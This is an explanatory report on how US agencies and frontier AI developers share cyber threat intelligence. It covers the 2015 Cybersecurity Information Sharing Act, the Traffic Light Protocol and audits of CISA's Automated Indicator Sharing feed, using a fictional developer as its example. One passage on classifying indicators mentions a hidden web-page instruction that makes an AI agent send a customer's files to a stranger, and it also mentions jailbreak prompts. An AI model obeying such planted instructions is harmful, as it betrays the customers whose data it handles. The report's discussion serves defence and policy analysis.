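# Threat intelligence sharing between government agencies and frontier AI companies

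## What threat intelligence is and how it passes between government and AI companies

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking whom, how and why, in a form that helps defenders act. American agencies and companies have exchanged it in an organized way since the late 1990s, mostly to protect infrastructure such as banks, power grids and telephone networks. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, joined later. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Foreign intelligence services now target these companies, and the agencies that track those services have information that no company can gather alone. The companies, in turn, see break-ins on their own networks and abuse of their own models before any agency does.

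*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines threat information as anything that might help an organization protect itself or detect an attacker. This information becomes intelligence once someone has combined, analyzed and interpreted it to support a decision. For example, an analyst could turn a list of ten thousand suspicious internet addresses into intelligence by explaining which forty matter to an AI company and why.

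### One intrusion, four layers

Suppose a fictional AI developer, Larkfield, notices an engineer's account logging in at three in the morning from a rented server abroad. Its security team finds that the engineer's laptop contains a file nobody at the company installed. The server's address and the file's hash (a short string computed from the file's contents and used to identify it) are indicators, which are technical signs that an attack is coming, under way or complete. Another company can load them into its security tools within minutes and search its own records for matches. But indicators become outdated quickly, because the intruder can rent a new server and alter the file the same afternoon.

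Larkfield's team then traces the intrusion back to its start. The engineer had answered a recruiter on a networking site and opened a "coding exercise" that carried the file. The file stole the browser's login session, so the intruder needed no password. The intruder then used the company's own administration tools and copied documents out at night, in pieces too small to set off an alarm. This second layer is the attacker's technique. It stays useful longer than an address because a group that has to abandon its technique must develop and test another. Johnson and colleagues list this added burden on attackers among the benefits of sharing.

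Attribution is the judgment that a particular group or state is behind an attack. The file shares code with one used against a chip designer a year earlier. Larkfield may suspect a government from this, but an agency that has followed the same group for years can say much more. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes a checklist for companies that covers who the attacker was and whether that attribution is unverified, speculative or confirmed. The attacker's identity affects the defense, because a criminal gang will often move on to an easier victim, whereas a state service with orders to get into Larkfield will probably be back.

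The deepest layer is the attacker's intention. For example, an agency might intercept a message showing that the service wants the training methods for Larkfield's next model and will send a job applicant if the break-in fails. Larkfield could not have learned this from its own records. Once told, it would strengthen the protection of its research notes and screen job applicants more carefully.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, sorts the same material by audience. Tactical information, such as indicators, goes to security teams for immediate use. Operational information describes an attacker's campaigns and methods and helps managers plan defenses. Strategic information helps executives judge which states are targeting the company and how much to spend on defending against them. One industry expert interviewed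 for the study said that government sends too much tactical data, which firms can often get for themselves, and too few assessments of use to executives. This is only one person's view, but it is consistent with a wider complaint in the study that agencies sometimes send information that is neither relevant nor usable.

### What foreign services want from a developer

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A developer's research can be worth as much, because a rival who knows how the developer got its results can skip the failed experiments. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covered a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, argued at the hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking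 at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said that American counterintelligence had lagged well behind, partly because counterterrorism drew resources away from it after 2001.

Spies can target AI companies through their staff. Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Around October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleges that the engineer had contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) covers the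 arrest alongside hiring data. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22. These figures indicate how worried the companies are, but they don't measure how often spies succeed.

A foreign company can also profit from an AI model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It takes only accounts and a great many questions, with no need to break in anywhere. In September 2026, three US agencies accused China-based companies of distilling American developers' models, using tactics the agencies called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

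Most public warnings about spying on AI companies concern China, but it is not the only suspect. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, that also named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. The National Security Agency (NSA) referred more generally to foreign services "actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" in a statement to Lotz for *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026).

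### What each side sees

An intelligence agency can read a foreign service's communications, follow its servers from victim to victim and sometimes learn of a plan before anyone carries it out. But it cannot see inside Larkfield's network or read what Larkfield's customers type into the model. Larkfield knows which engineer opened which file and which accounts are asking for malicious code, but it knows little about whether the same people attacked a competitor last month. Sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", in the words of the security specialist Tony Sager, whom Johnson and colleagues quote.

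Mitch and colleagues sketch how a full exchange might run:

1. Intelligence agencies learn of a phishing campaign (messages that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password) against AI companies. They write a tear line, a version that leaves out how they know.
2. A lead agency passes the tear line to the companies' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems and report back, even if they found nothing.
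4. The lead agency pools the answers, removes the companies' names and returns the result to the intelligence agencies.
5. Companies that found traces receive further details.

Reports of finding nothing are easy to neglect, but agencies can use them to learn how far a campaign has spread. The sketch also assumes a lead agency. Mitch and colleagues recommended that the government choose one, after interviewees complained that the number of contact points was confusing.

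### The agencies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It also runs a unit for AI security, and one of its officials told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency wanted to share what it knew about state actors so that frontier companies could "disrupt the activity at scale". The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States, and companies often learn of a break-in from its agents. CISA, a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security, helps other federal agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. It issues warnings and collects voluntary reports, but it is not a police force or a spy service.

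The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST. It tests models and works with developers on voluntary standards, so it knows the companies well. Some have proposed it as the companies' main contact in government, though Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work that depends on intelligence. The National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021, advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across agencies. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the 18 organizations of the intelligence community and manages the list of priorities that guides what they collect. If threats to AI developers rank low on that list, the government will have less to share with developers, even if the channels for sharing are good.

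### ISACs and the Traffic Light Protocol

Companies also exchange information among themselves, often through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Members report what they have seen, and the center's staff analyze it and send warnings to the other members. ISACs originated in a presidential directive of May 1998 that authorized each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*. They are private bodies governed by their members. They coordinate with one another and with government through the National Council of ISACs, which has 28 member organizations. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, only 17 percent of practitioners at organizations using threat intelligence named such centers as their primary source.

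Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender of a sensitive report labels each item to show who else may read it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the label definitions, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the current ones.

| Label | Who may see the item |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, or who were in the meeting |
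| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If Larkfield sends an ISAC an item marked AMBER, the center's management may pass it to the members, but a fellow member who receives the item directly from Larkfield may not pass it to the others. Under AMBER+STRICT, even the management must ask Larkfield before sharing it. CISA tells government staff that they may still use AMBER+STRICT information to protect outside organizations, as long as they do not show those organizations the information.

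Traffic Light Protocol labels are not legally binding and do not override freedom-of-information laws. They are separate from the government's secrecy levels, which have legal force. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits federal agencies to following a sender's label, including a company's RED marking, except where law or existing policy conflicts with it.

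### Five kinds of information

Calls for more "sharing" between government and AI companies can refer to different things. Indicators are the simplest of these. They are small and technical, machines can exchange them, and they lose value within days or even hours.

A strategic warning tells leaders that a danger exists or is growing. The heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued one on June 22, 2026. In a statement that the NSA published, they said AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk and called for swift action. Security tools can't load such a statement, and any effect it has is on budgets and priorities.

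A software flaw is a weakness in a program, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. Suppose the program Larkfield's staff use to log in from home has one. The program's maker needs to know early so it can write a fix, but sharing the flaw widely before the fix is ready would help attackers. Indicators, by contrast, are most useful when many defenders get them at once. CISA therefore asks companies to send non-public demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw through a separate disclosure channel.

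Reports of model misuse concern attacks on people other than the developer. For example, a developer might notice that a state hacking group is using its chatbot to draft phishing messages to a foreign ministry. Its evidence is largely what a customer typed, which raises privacy questions that an attacker's network address seldom does.

Findings about a model's own capabilities may involve no attacker. For example, Larkfield might discover in testing that its unreleased model can break into a well-defended network without human help. An agency would want to know, but the usual channels were not designed for such findings. CISA's playbook excludes AI safety, meaning risks to life, health, property or the environment. CISA also notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main law protecting companies that share information, covers AI-related information only if it qualifies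 as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. A report that says only that a model has become dangerously capable does not clearly qualify as either.

### How to judge an exchange

Exchanges this different can be compared only by asking the same questions of each. Was the information an address, a warning, a flaw, an account of misuse or a test result? Which direction did it go, and did the recipient send anything back? How quickly did it arrive, relative to how soon that kind of information goes out of date? What legal protection did the sender have, and did it cover the information sent?

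Counts of participants, meetings and messages do not show whether sharing changed a company's defenses. Mitch and colleagues point to many federal sharing platforms that industry hardly used or that did not improve the information available, and they warn that a team with more reports than it can process may miss the one it needed. At Larkfield, good evidence of a change would be a login that the company's systems refused because an agency had sent the address the day before.

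## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and what it covers for AI companies

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 because companies feared that sharing information about attacks could lead to customer lawsuits over personal details, antitrust claims for cooperating with rivals, and fines from regulators. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and the Act removes much of the legal risk for companies that do it. It predates commercial chatbots by years and does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), an explainer for lawmakers. An AI developer therefore has to fit its information into definitions that Congress wrote for ordinary computer networks.

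### What a company may share

The law protects two kinds of information. The first is a cyber threat indicator, which means information "necessary to describe or identify" something on a list in the statute. The list includes:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weak points
- "a method of defeating a security control" or of exploiting a weakness in a system
- the weakness itself, which the statute calls a security vulnerability
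- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- "malicious cyber command and control", meaning the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines
- the harm an incident caused or could cause, including a description of what the attacker took
- "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", unless another law forbids disclosing it

The second kind is a defensive measure, which the Act defines as "an action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. A firewall rule is one example. The definition excludes anything that damages someone else's system or gives unauthorized access to it, such as breaking into an attacker's server to delete stolen files.

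Both definitions depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. The statute defines one as an action, "not protected by the First Amendment", on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or its data. The definition excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service or a consumer license.

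*Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, explains how the government reads these terms but has no legal force. A company may share with any federal agency, a state or local government, another company or an ISAC, but only for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. Sharing with a foreign government falls outside the Act. Larkfield, the fictional developer from the previous section, could lawfully send an intruder's address to Britain's AI Security Institute, but the Act would not protect it for doing so.

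### Removing personal information

Before sharing an indicator, a company must review it, either manually or with software, and remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. The duty covers only what the company knows at the time, so it keeps its protection if it shares a name that nobody recognized as a name. If it leaves in a name it knew to be irrelevant, it loses all of the Act's protections for that report, although the Act itself imposes no penalty.

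DHS and DOJ use a phishing email to explain what personal information can be shared. Companies can share the sender's address, the subject line, the malicious link and the attached file, even if some of them identify a person. They should usually remove the recipients' names. If other defenders need to know whom the attacker chose, a job category such as "senior management" is often enough. But if an attacker has taken over one employee's account at a large company and is sending phishing messages from it, the exact address may be included, because outsiders could not otherwise distinguish those messages from the company's ordinary mail.

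The entire contents of a compromised hard drive, or network logs sent in bulk, would probably include a lot of material that is not an indicator, so Larkfield would have to extract the relevant parts first. DHS and DOJ ask for particular care with text that users have written, which makes up much of what an AI developer holds.

### The protections

If someone sues a company for sharing information in line with the Act, the court must promptly dismiss the case. This protection also covers the system monitoring that often precedes sharing. Customers could still sue Larkfield over the breach itself, because the protection does not cover the weak password that let the intruder in.

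The liability shield also depends on how a company shares an indicator. The company gets the shield by sending the indicator to CISA through a web form, by email or through Automated Indicator Sharing, the agency's machine-to-machine feed. CISA must then automatically pass the indicator to six other departments and offices, including the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, and the Justice Department, which contains the FBI. A company that goes straight to the FBI does not get the shield, even if the FBI forwards the material to CISA at once. Once CISA has the indicator, however, the company can discuss it with the FBI or the NSA and be fully protected. A similar exception covers reports to a company's own federal regulator, which helps a bank more than an AI developer. Lacking the shield may not matter much when a company is reporting a crime, since DHS and DOJ say that sharing with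 law enforcement generally raises no liability issues.

| Protection | Sent to CISA | Sent straight to the FBI or NSA | Sent to another company or an ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides laws that would forbid the sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Only in follow-up about an indicator already sent to CISA or a regulator | Yes |
| Antitrust exemption | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
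| Exemption from public-records laws | Yes | Yes | Once a government body receives it |
| Legal privilege and trade-secret status survive | Yes | Yes | No such provision |
| Regulators may not use it against the company | Yes | Yes | Once a government body receives it |

The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, and help each other respond to an attack. It does not permit them to fix prices, divide a market or swap customer lists. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore compare an intruder's methods, but could not use the same meeting to agree on which customers each would serve.

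The public-records exemption keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining a company's report through a freedom-of-information request. The privilege rule lets a company give the government an analysis its lawyers commissioned without losing the right to withhold it in court. The rule also preserves trade-secret protection, which matters if a company has to describe a stolen training method to report the theft. But it covers only disclosures to government, so Larkfield would need a separate agreement before giving the same analysis to a rival.

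Regulators may not use shared indicators to bring an enforcement action against a company or otherwise regulate its lawful activities, but they may use the indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules. For example, an agency could learn from Larkfield's report that attackers often break in using stolen login sessions and then require stronger logins across an industry, but it could not fine Larkfield based on the report.

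### Four items an AI developer might hold

The address of an intruder's server is the easiest case. DHS and DOJ list command-and-control server addresses among their examples of shareable indicators. Larkfield can send the address to CISA, an ISAC and a competitor with full protection, and there is seldom any personal information to remove first.

A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the safeguard was protecting. Under the statute, a security control protects a system or its data from unauthorized interference. If a hidden instruction in a web page makes Larkfield's AI agent send a customer's files to a stranger, the instruction qualifies as an indicator because it is a method of defeating a security control. A prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a toxin probably does not qualify, because the safeguard was there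 to protect people and no computer or data was harmed. A prompt that gets the model to write malicious code falls between these cases. The code is an indicator, and DHS and DOJ accept that background information can count when it is necessary to describe a threat. Larkfield could argue that the prompt meets that test, at least if someone has used the code or plans to.

The Act may not cover distillation. Suppose Larkfield finds 3,000 accounts being used to ask its model coordinated questions in order to train a competing one. If this activity only violates a consumer term of service, it is not a cybersecurity threat under the statute. The definition also excludes authorized activity with unwelcome side effects, and DHS and DOJ give heavy use of bandwidth as an example. Paying for a model's answers and receiving them seems similar.

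Larkfield could still argue that distillation counts as a cyber threat. Distillers may use stolen accounts or false identities, which makes their access unauthorized and goes beyond a breach of terms. The exclusion mentions only consumer agreements, and business customers may have signed a commercial contract. Larkfield could also claim that the distillers were extracting confidential information about how its model works. The address of a server used to hijack accounts would be safe to share. Sharing a list of paying customers who were suspected because their questions were so good would be much riskier, particularly if it went to a competitor, because Larkfield would lose the antitrust exemption along with the other protections. Federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but that statement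 is also about cyber threats.

A mathematical weakness that a model has found in an encryption method probably qualifies as a security vulnerability under the Act. The statute defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control, and an encryption method is a procedure. DHS and DOJ point out that a vulnerability need not have harmed anyone. On this reading, the Act covers findings like those Anthropic and OpenAI took to the government in December 2026. Coverage is least certain for a weakness in a method that no product uses, because that method is not yet protecting anything. The Act covers only the information necessary to describe the weakness, so it probably does not cover a warning that the same model could find ten more.

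### A suspected spy's chats and the Stored Communications Act

The fifth item is the text of a suspected spy's conversations with a chatbot. Suppose a Larkfield customer spends a week asking how to befriend an engineer at a defense contractor, then asks for a phishing email to send that engineer. Larkfield suspects the customer works for a foreign intelligence service and wants to tell the FBI.

A second law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally bars companies that provide communication or data-processing services to the public from voluntarily giving the contents of customers' communications to anyone. Congress wrote it with email and rented computers in mind, and chatbots fit it awkwardly because the customer is writing to a machine rather than another person. A chatbot might count as a data-processing service, but that category can exclude companies whose terms allow them to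 read customers' data for purposes other than storing or processing it. A cautious developer will assume that the law applies.

The law has exceptions. A provider may voluntarily give the contents of communications to the government in these circumstances, among others:

1. The sender or the intended recipient consents. A developer could argue that it is the recipient of whatever customers type and can consent on its own behalf, but this is a bold reading of a law meant to protect customers.
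2. Disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. This would help if the spy were attacking Larkfield, but the target here is a defense contractor.
3. The provider came across the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime. In that case it may tell law enforcement. Larkfield would struggle to call the discovery inadvertent if it runs software to look for such conversations.
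4. The provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. A week of questions about making friends is unlikely to meet that test.

If none of these applies, the FBI normally needs a warrant to obtain the text. A provider may give account records, such as names, payment details and login times, to another company without any special reason, but it needs an exception or legal process to give them to the government. Larkfield could therefore find it easier to warn a competitor about the account than to warn the FBI.

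The 2015 Act changes this for part of the conversation by allowing companies to share indicators "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which DHS and DOJ take to override conflicting federal civil and criminal laws. The text of the phishing email, the link inside it and the address the customer logged in from are plausible indicators. DHS and DOJ also say that when an attacker is using a cloud provider's rented servers, the provider may tell the government about the attacker's methods and the victims' identities if this helps protect the victims. Larkfield is in a similar position.

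The week of questions about befriending the engineer is harder to share under the Act. Recruiting someone over drinks is espionage, but it is not an action "on or through an information system", and sharing the questions to help catch a spy is not obviously a cybersecurity purpose. The prudent course would be to send CISA the phishing material and hold the rest until the government gets a warrant, though the FBI would then know about the attack but little about the attacker at first.

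### The privacy case against the law

Critics in 2015 saw the Act as a way for the government to receive private communications without a warrant. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, cast the only vote against the bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee and called it a surveillance bill. A central objection is that the Act overrides other privacy laws, removing protections that Congress had adopted deliberately. The Act also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against companies that complied with it, which leaves customers little recourse if a company shared more than they would have liked.

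The critics also objected to how agencies may use the information they receive. Besides protecting computers, agencies may use it to respond to threats of death or serious economic harm, and to investigate fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Someone whose words reach CISA in a report about malware could therefore become a suspect in a different kind of case.

Supporters answer that the Act covers mainly technical data, that companies must remove irrelevant personal information, and that agencies must notify Americans whose information was shared illegally. They can also cite the Congressional Research Service, which reports that recent inspector general reviews did not find any sharing of personal information that violated the Act.

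This record is reassuring about the data the program has carried so far, but most of that data is unlike a chat log. Automated Indicator Sharing mainly distributes indicators that government agencies supply, and its standard fields leave little room for personal information. AI developers hold millions of conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages and work. A developer that shared extracts from these would have to judge for itself which sentences were necessary to describe a threat, and a clean record on sharing server addresses is weak evidence of how well it would do that.

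### Lapses and renewals

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and its protections lapsed on October 1, 2025, as a dispute over government funding led to a shutdown. A funding bill restored them that November, until January 30, 2026. After another lapse at the end of January, the main spending law for the 2026 fiscal year extended them to September 30. The next stopgap funding bill moved the date to December 11, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

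Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected under the statute. A lapse also does not make sharing illegal. Companies can still report crimes, rely on the exceptions in the Stored Communications Act and use whatever contracts they have with one another. But they lose the override of conflicting laws, the guaranteed dismissal of lawsuits and the statutory exemptions. Larkfield would probably still send an intruder's address to CISA during a lapse, because hardly anyone would have grounds to sue. It would have much more reason to hesitate before sharing the phishing email from its customer's chat.

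There is less evidence about what companies did. Industry groups had warned that sharing would fall, and federal officials had said that a lapse would disrupt the real-time exchange of threat information, according to Defense One. But when the Congressional Research Service updated its explainer in May 2026, it wrote only that companies "may be less willing" to share without the protections, and it gave no count of reports before and during the lapses. Sharing could have fallen, but a drop would be hard to see from outside because most of this sharing is private. The argument that the law is indispensable rests more on what lawyers and trade groups expected than on a measured drop.

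Most of the government and much of industry want a long renewal. In November, major business groups were asking Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defense authorization bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups, which included banks and utilities, wanted the protections to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

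The proposals differ in how much of the law they would rewrite. Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed a ten-year renewal that would leave the text largely unchanged. They later offered a renamed version that would also protect companies that shared information during the lapse. In the House, Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, proposed a ten-year renewal with definitions updated to account for AI. For developers, the updated definitions could matter more than the length of the renewal. A bill that mentioned AI only as a tool for hackers would do little for Larkfield, whose difficult cases involve attacks on a model and misuse of it. The Congressional Research Service's options for Congress include broadening the definitions and requiring some companies, such as cloud providers, to share what they know.

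Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has been the main obstacle to a long-term renewal. He says that any such renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He accuses CISA, the agency, of having pressed social media companies to take down lawful posts, and wants the law to bar it from doing so again. Peters has replied that the information-sharing law has nothing to do with that dispute and that people confuse the law with the agency because they share an acronym, which helps explain the new name.

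The text of the law mostly supports Peters. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes anything the First Amendment protects, so the Act would not protect a company that reported a customer's political opinions. This does not fully answer Paul, because the definition limits what companies may send but not what officials may ask a social media company to remove. The speech provision would therefore address conduct the Act does not govern, and Congress could pass it separately.

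On December 8, 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire again, House leaders released another stopgap bill. It would extend the Act and fund the government through March 19, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). A longer renewal may become more likely in the new year, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the committee chair. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, to replace him.

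### The White House memo of December 7, 2026

The Trump administration has repeatedly asked Congress for a multi-year renewal of the act. On December 7, it also issued a White House memo, which did not need congressional approval, telling regulatory agencies to immediately review their policies on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

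President Trump's memo gives agencies 12 months to act. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, describes the aim as a safe harbor, a promise that companies will not face legal trouble for information they volunteer in good faith. The memo covers incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report and strengthen their defenses. One official told Bloomberg that AI had changed the threat environment.

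The memo could go further than the 2015 Act, which protects a company only from the consequences of sharing information. A company that reported an incident under the new policy might also escape some of the consequences of the incident itself. For example, if Larkfield had stored customer data carelessly, a regulator could agree not to penalize it for a breach it reported voluntarily. This might encourage companies to report early, but it could also excuse poor security, depending on how strictly agencies enforce the duty to repair.

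In other respects the memo is much weaker. A president can direct how agencies use their discretion, but only a statute can make a court dismiss a customer's lawsuit, exempt competitors from antitrust law or override the Stored Communications Act. The memo might reassure a developer that fears a regulator, but it would do little for one deciding whether to send a customer's chats to the FBI.

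## Automated Indicator Sharing and what audits of government programs found

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is CISA's free machine-to-machine feed of cyber threat indicators for agencies, companies and foreign partners. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2016 to comply with the 2015 Act, which also required seven inspectors general to report to Congress every two years on how agencies were sharing threat information. Most exchanges between government and companies leave no public record, but AIS has years of published counts and five reviews by the department's inspector general. This makes it the best available test of whether this kind of sharing works.

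### From sender to subscriber

Suppose Larkfield wants to share the address of the server its intruder used.

1. Larkfield accepts the terms of use and builds or buys software that handles two open standards. STIX is a format for describing a threat, and TAXII is a protocol for sending that description from one machine to another, as CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works* explains.
2. Larkfield's software sends the record to CISA's server. A program scans it for possible personal information and sets aside anything suspicious for an analyst, who deletes it unless it relates directly to the threat.
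3. CISA removes Larkfield's name by default.
4. CISA adds an opinion score, which reflects whether other sources corroborate the indicator. It also keeps an "allow list" of items known to be harmless, so that the feed does not distribute them as threats.
5. The server offers the indicator to subscribers in one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, another is for all participants, and the third is for companies that have signed a closer collaboration agreement. Subscribers' software can discard items below a chosen score and load the rest into security tools.

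Companies can also receive the data indirectly, through an ISAC or a commercial security product. CISA's analysts remove the sensitive parts of indicators from secret sources and enter the rest into an unclassified system. The background may stay classified, so a subscriber can receive an address without learning why it matters.

### Participants and indicators

The newest counts come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit of activity through 2024. The last column includes defensive measures as well as indicators.

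| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Participation in AIS fell by 65 percent from its peak in 2020, which the auditors blamed on poor outreach. Their previous audit, in September 2024, found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting organizations to supply data and had stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. One major participant discovered the service only through its own research. But half of the participants had already left by 2021, so the pause in promotion cannot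 explain most of the loss. Some organizations may have decided that the data was not worth the effort of connecting.

The number of items shared varied even more, mostly because of two contributors. One federal agency, which had supplied about nine million items, stopped in 2022, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. In March 2024, a private cybersecurity platform joined and began sharing data from its customers. That year it supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one.

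These percentages work out to about 4.4 million items in each collection. They are probably the same items, in which case the total of 10.3 million counts most items twice. Without this company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly 40 percent more than in 2023 rather than almost ten times as much.

Auditors had struggled with the counts before. CISA reported that the number of indicators rose 162 percent from 2019 to 2020, but the DHS Office of Inspector General could not confirm the increase for its report *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had lost their reporting dashboard in 2018 because of staff shortages, so they had to ask a contractor to run a query. The documents they gave the auditors were incomplete and contradicted one another.

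### Missing context and late delivery

For the 2022 audit, the inspector general's team interviewed eight participants, three of them federal. The participants said that most indicators lacked enough context to act on. The auditors did not measure how much context the indicators carried, so this finding rests on these few interviews.

If Larkfield receives an address without context, it cannot tell whether a criminal gang used the server last year or a foreign service is using it this week to attack AI companies. If it blocks the address, it may cut off a harmless business that has since rented the same server. Participants reported false alarms, including some from items that turned out to be legitimate.

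The auditors gave several causes. The system had few fields for context, and some of them were optional or restricted. CISA lacked staff and lost two contractor positions in August 2021 when funding ran out. Some agencies left out agreed markings, such as the original source and the date of last activity. Smaller agencies and companies could email a report but could not easily convert it into the format AIS requires. In March 2022, CISA released a new version with more contextual fields and the opinion score.

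The complaints continued after the upgrade. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) combines reviews of seven departments and agencies for 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Department said many items still arrived without enough information to tell whether they were relevant, and it used outside software to fill the gaps. The Treasury's security operations center said information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The center had chosen to receive CISA's data through a commercial aggregator instead of AIS, and the aggregator may have caused some of the delay. Another Treasury office said its information was timely.

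The inspectors general still concluded that agencies' sharing was generally timely and adequate. They counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible". An agency can meet that standard by working as fast as its procedures allow, even if the attacker has abandoned a server by the time the warning about it arrives.

Private participants told the DHS Office of Inspector General in 2025 that AIS was useful and effective for protecting their systems. But the auditors had asked 135 participants for feedback and only ten responded, none of them federal. Satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

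The surge in shared items is also hard to see in what agencies received. CISA made all of the 2024 items available to every participating agency. The Energy Department received about 275,000, up by half from the year before, while the Justice Department's total fell by a third to about 123,000. Agencies may filter and count differently, but these figures suggest that most of the millions of additional items never reached an analyst.

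The joint report also offers modest reassurance about the privacy objections to the 2015 Act. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall any case in which information shared under the Act served as evidence. However, the Justice Department does not keep a count, and investigators can use a tip without presenting it in court.

### Complaints about other programs

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar problems beyond AIS. It consulted 14 agencies and seven outside organizations for its 2023 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Representatives of one outside organization said the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after it was discovered. Security concerns were another long-standing obstacle. GAO also recommended that CISA assess whether the government had the right mix of central and separate sharing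 channels and whether to retire any. It later listed this recommendation as a priority, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

The Justice Department told the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General that some companies hold back information because they expect cooperation with law enforcement to bring business or regulatory trouble. Some also worry about antitrust law, even though the 2015 Act contains an exemption.

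### Cost and the planned replacement

CISA told auditors that it spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, but it could not say how much of this went to AIS. It now puts the average cost of running AIS at $1 million a month.

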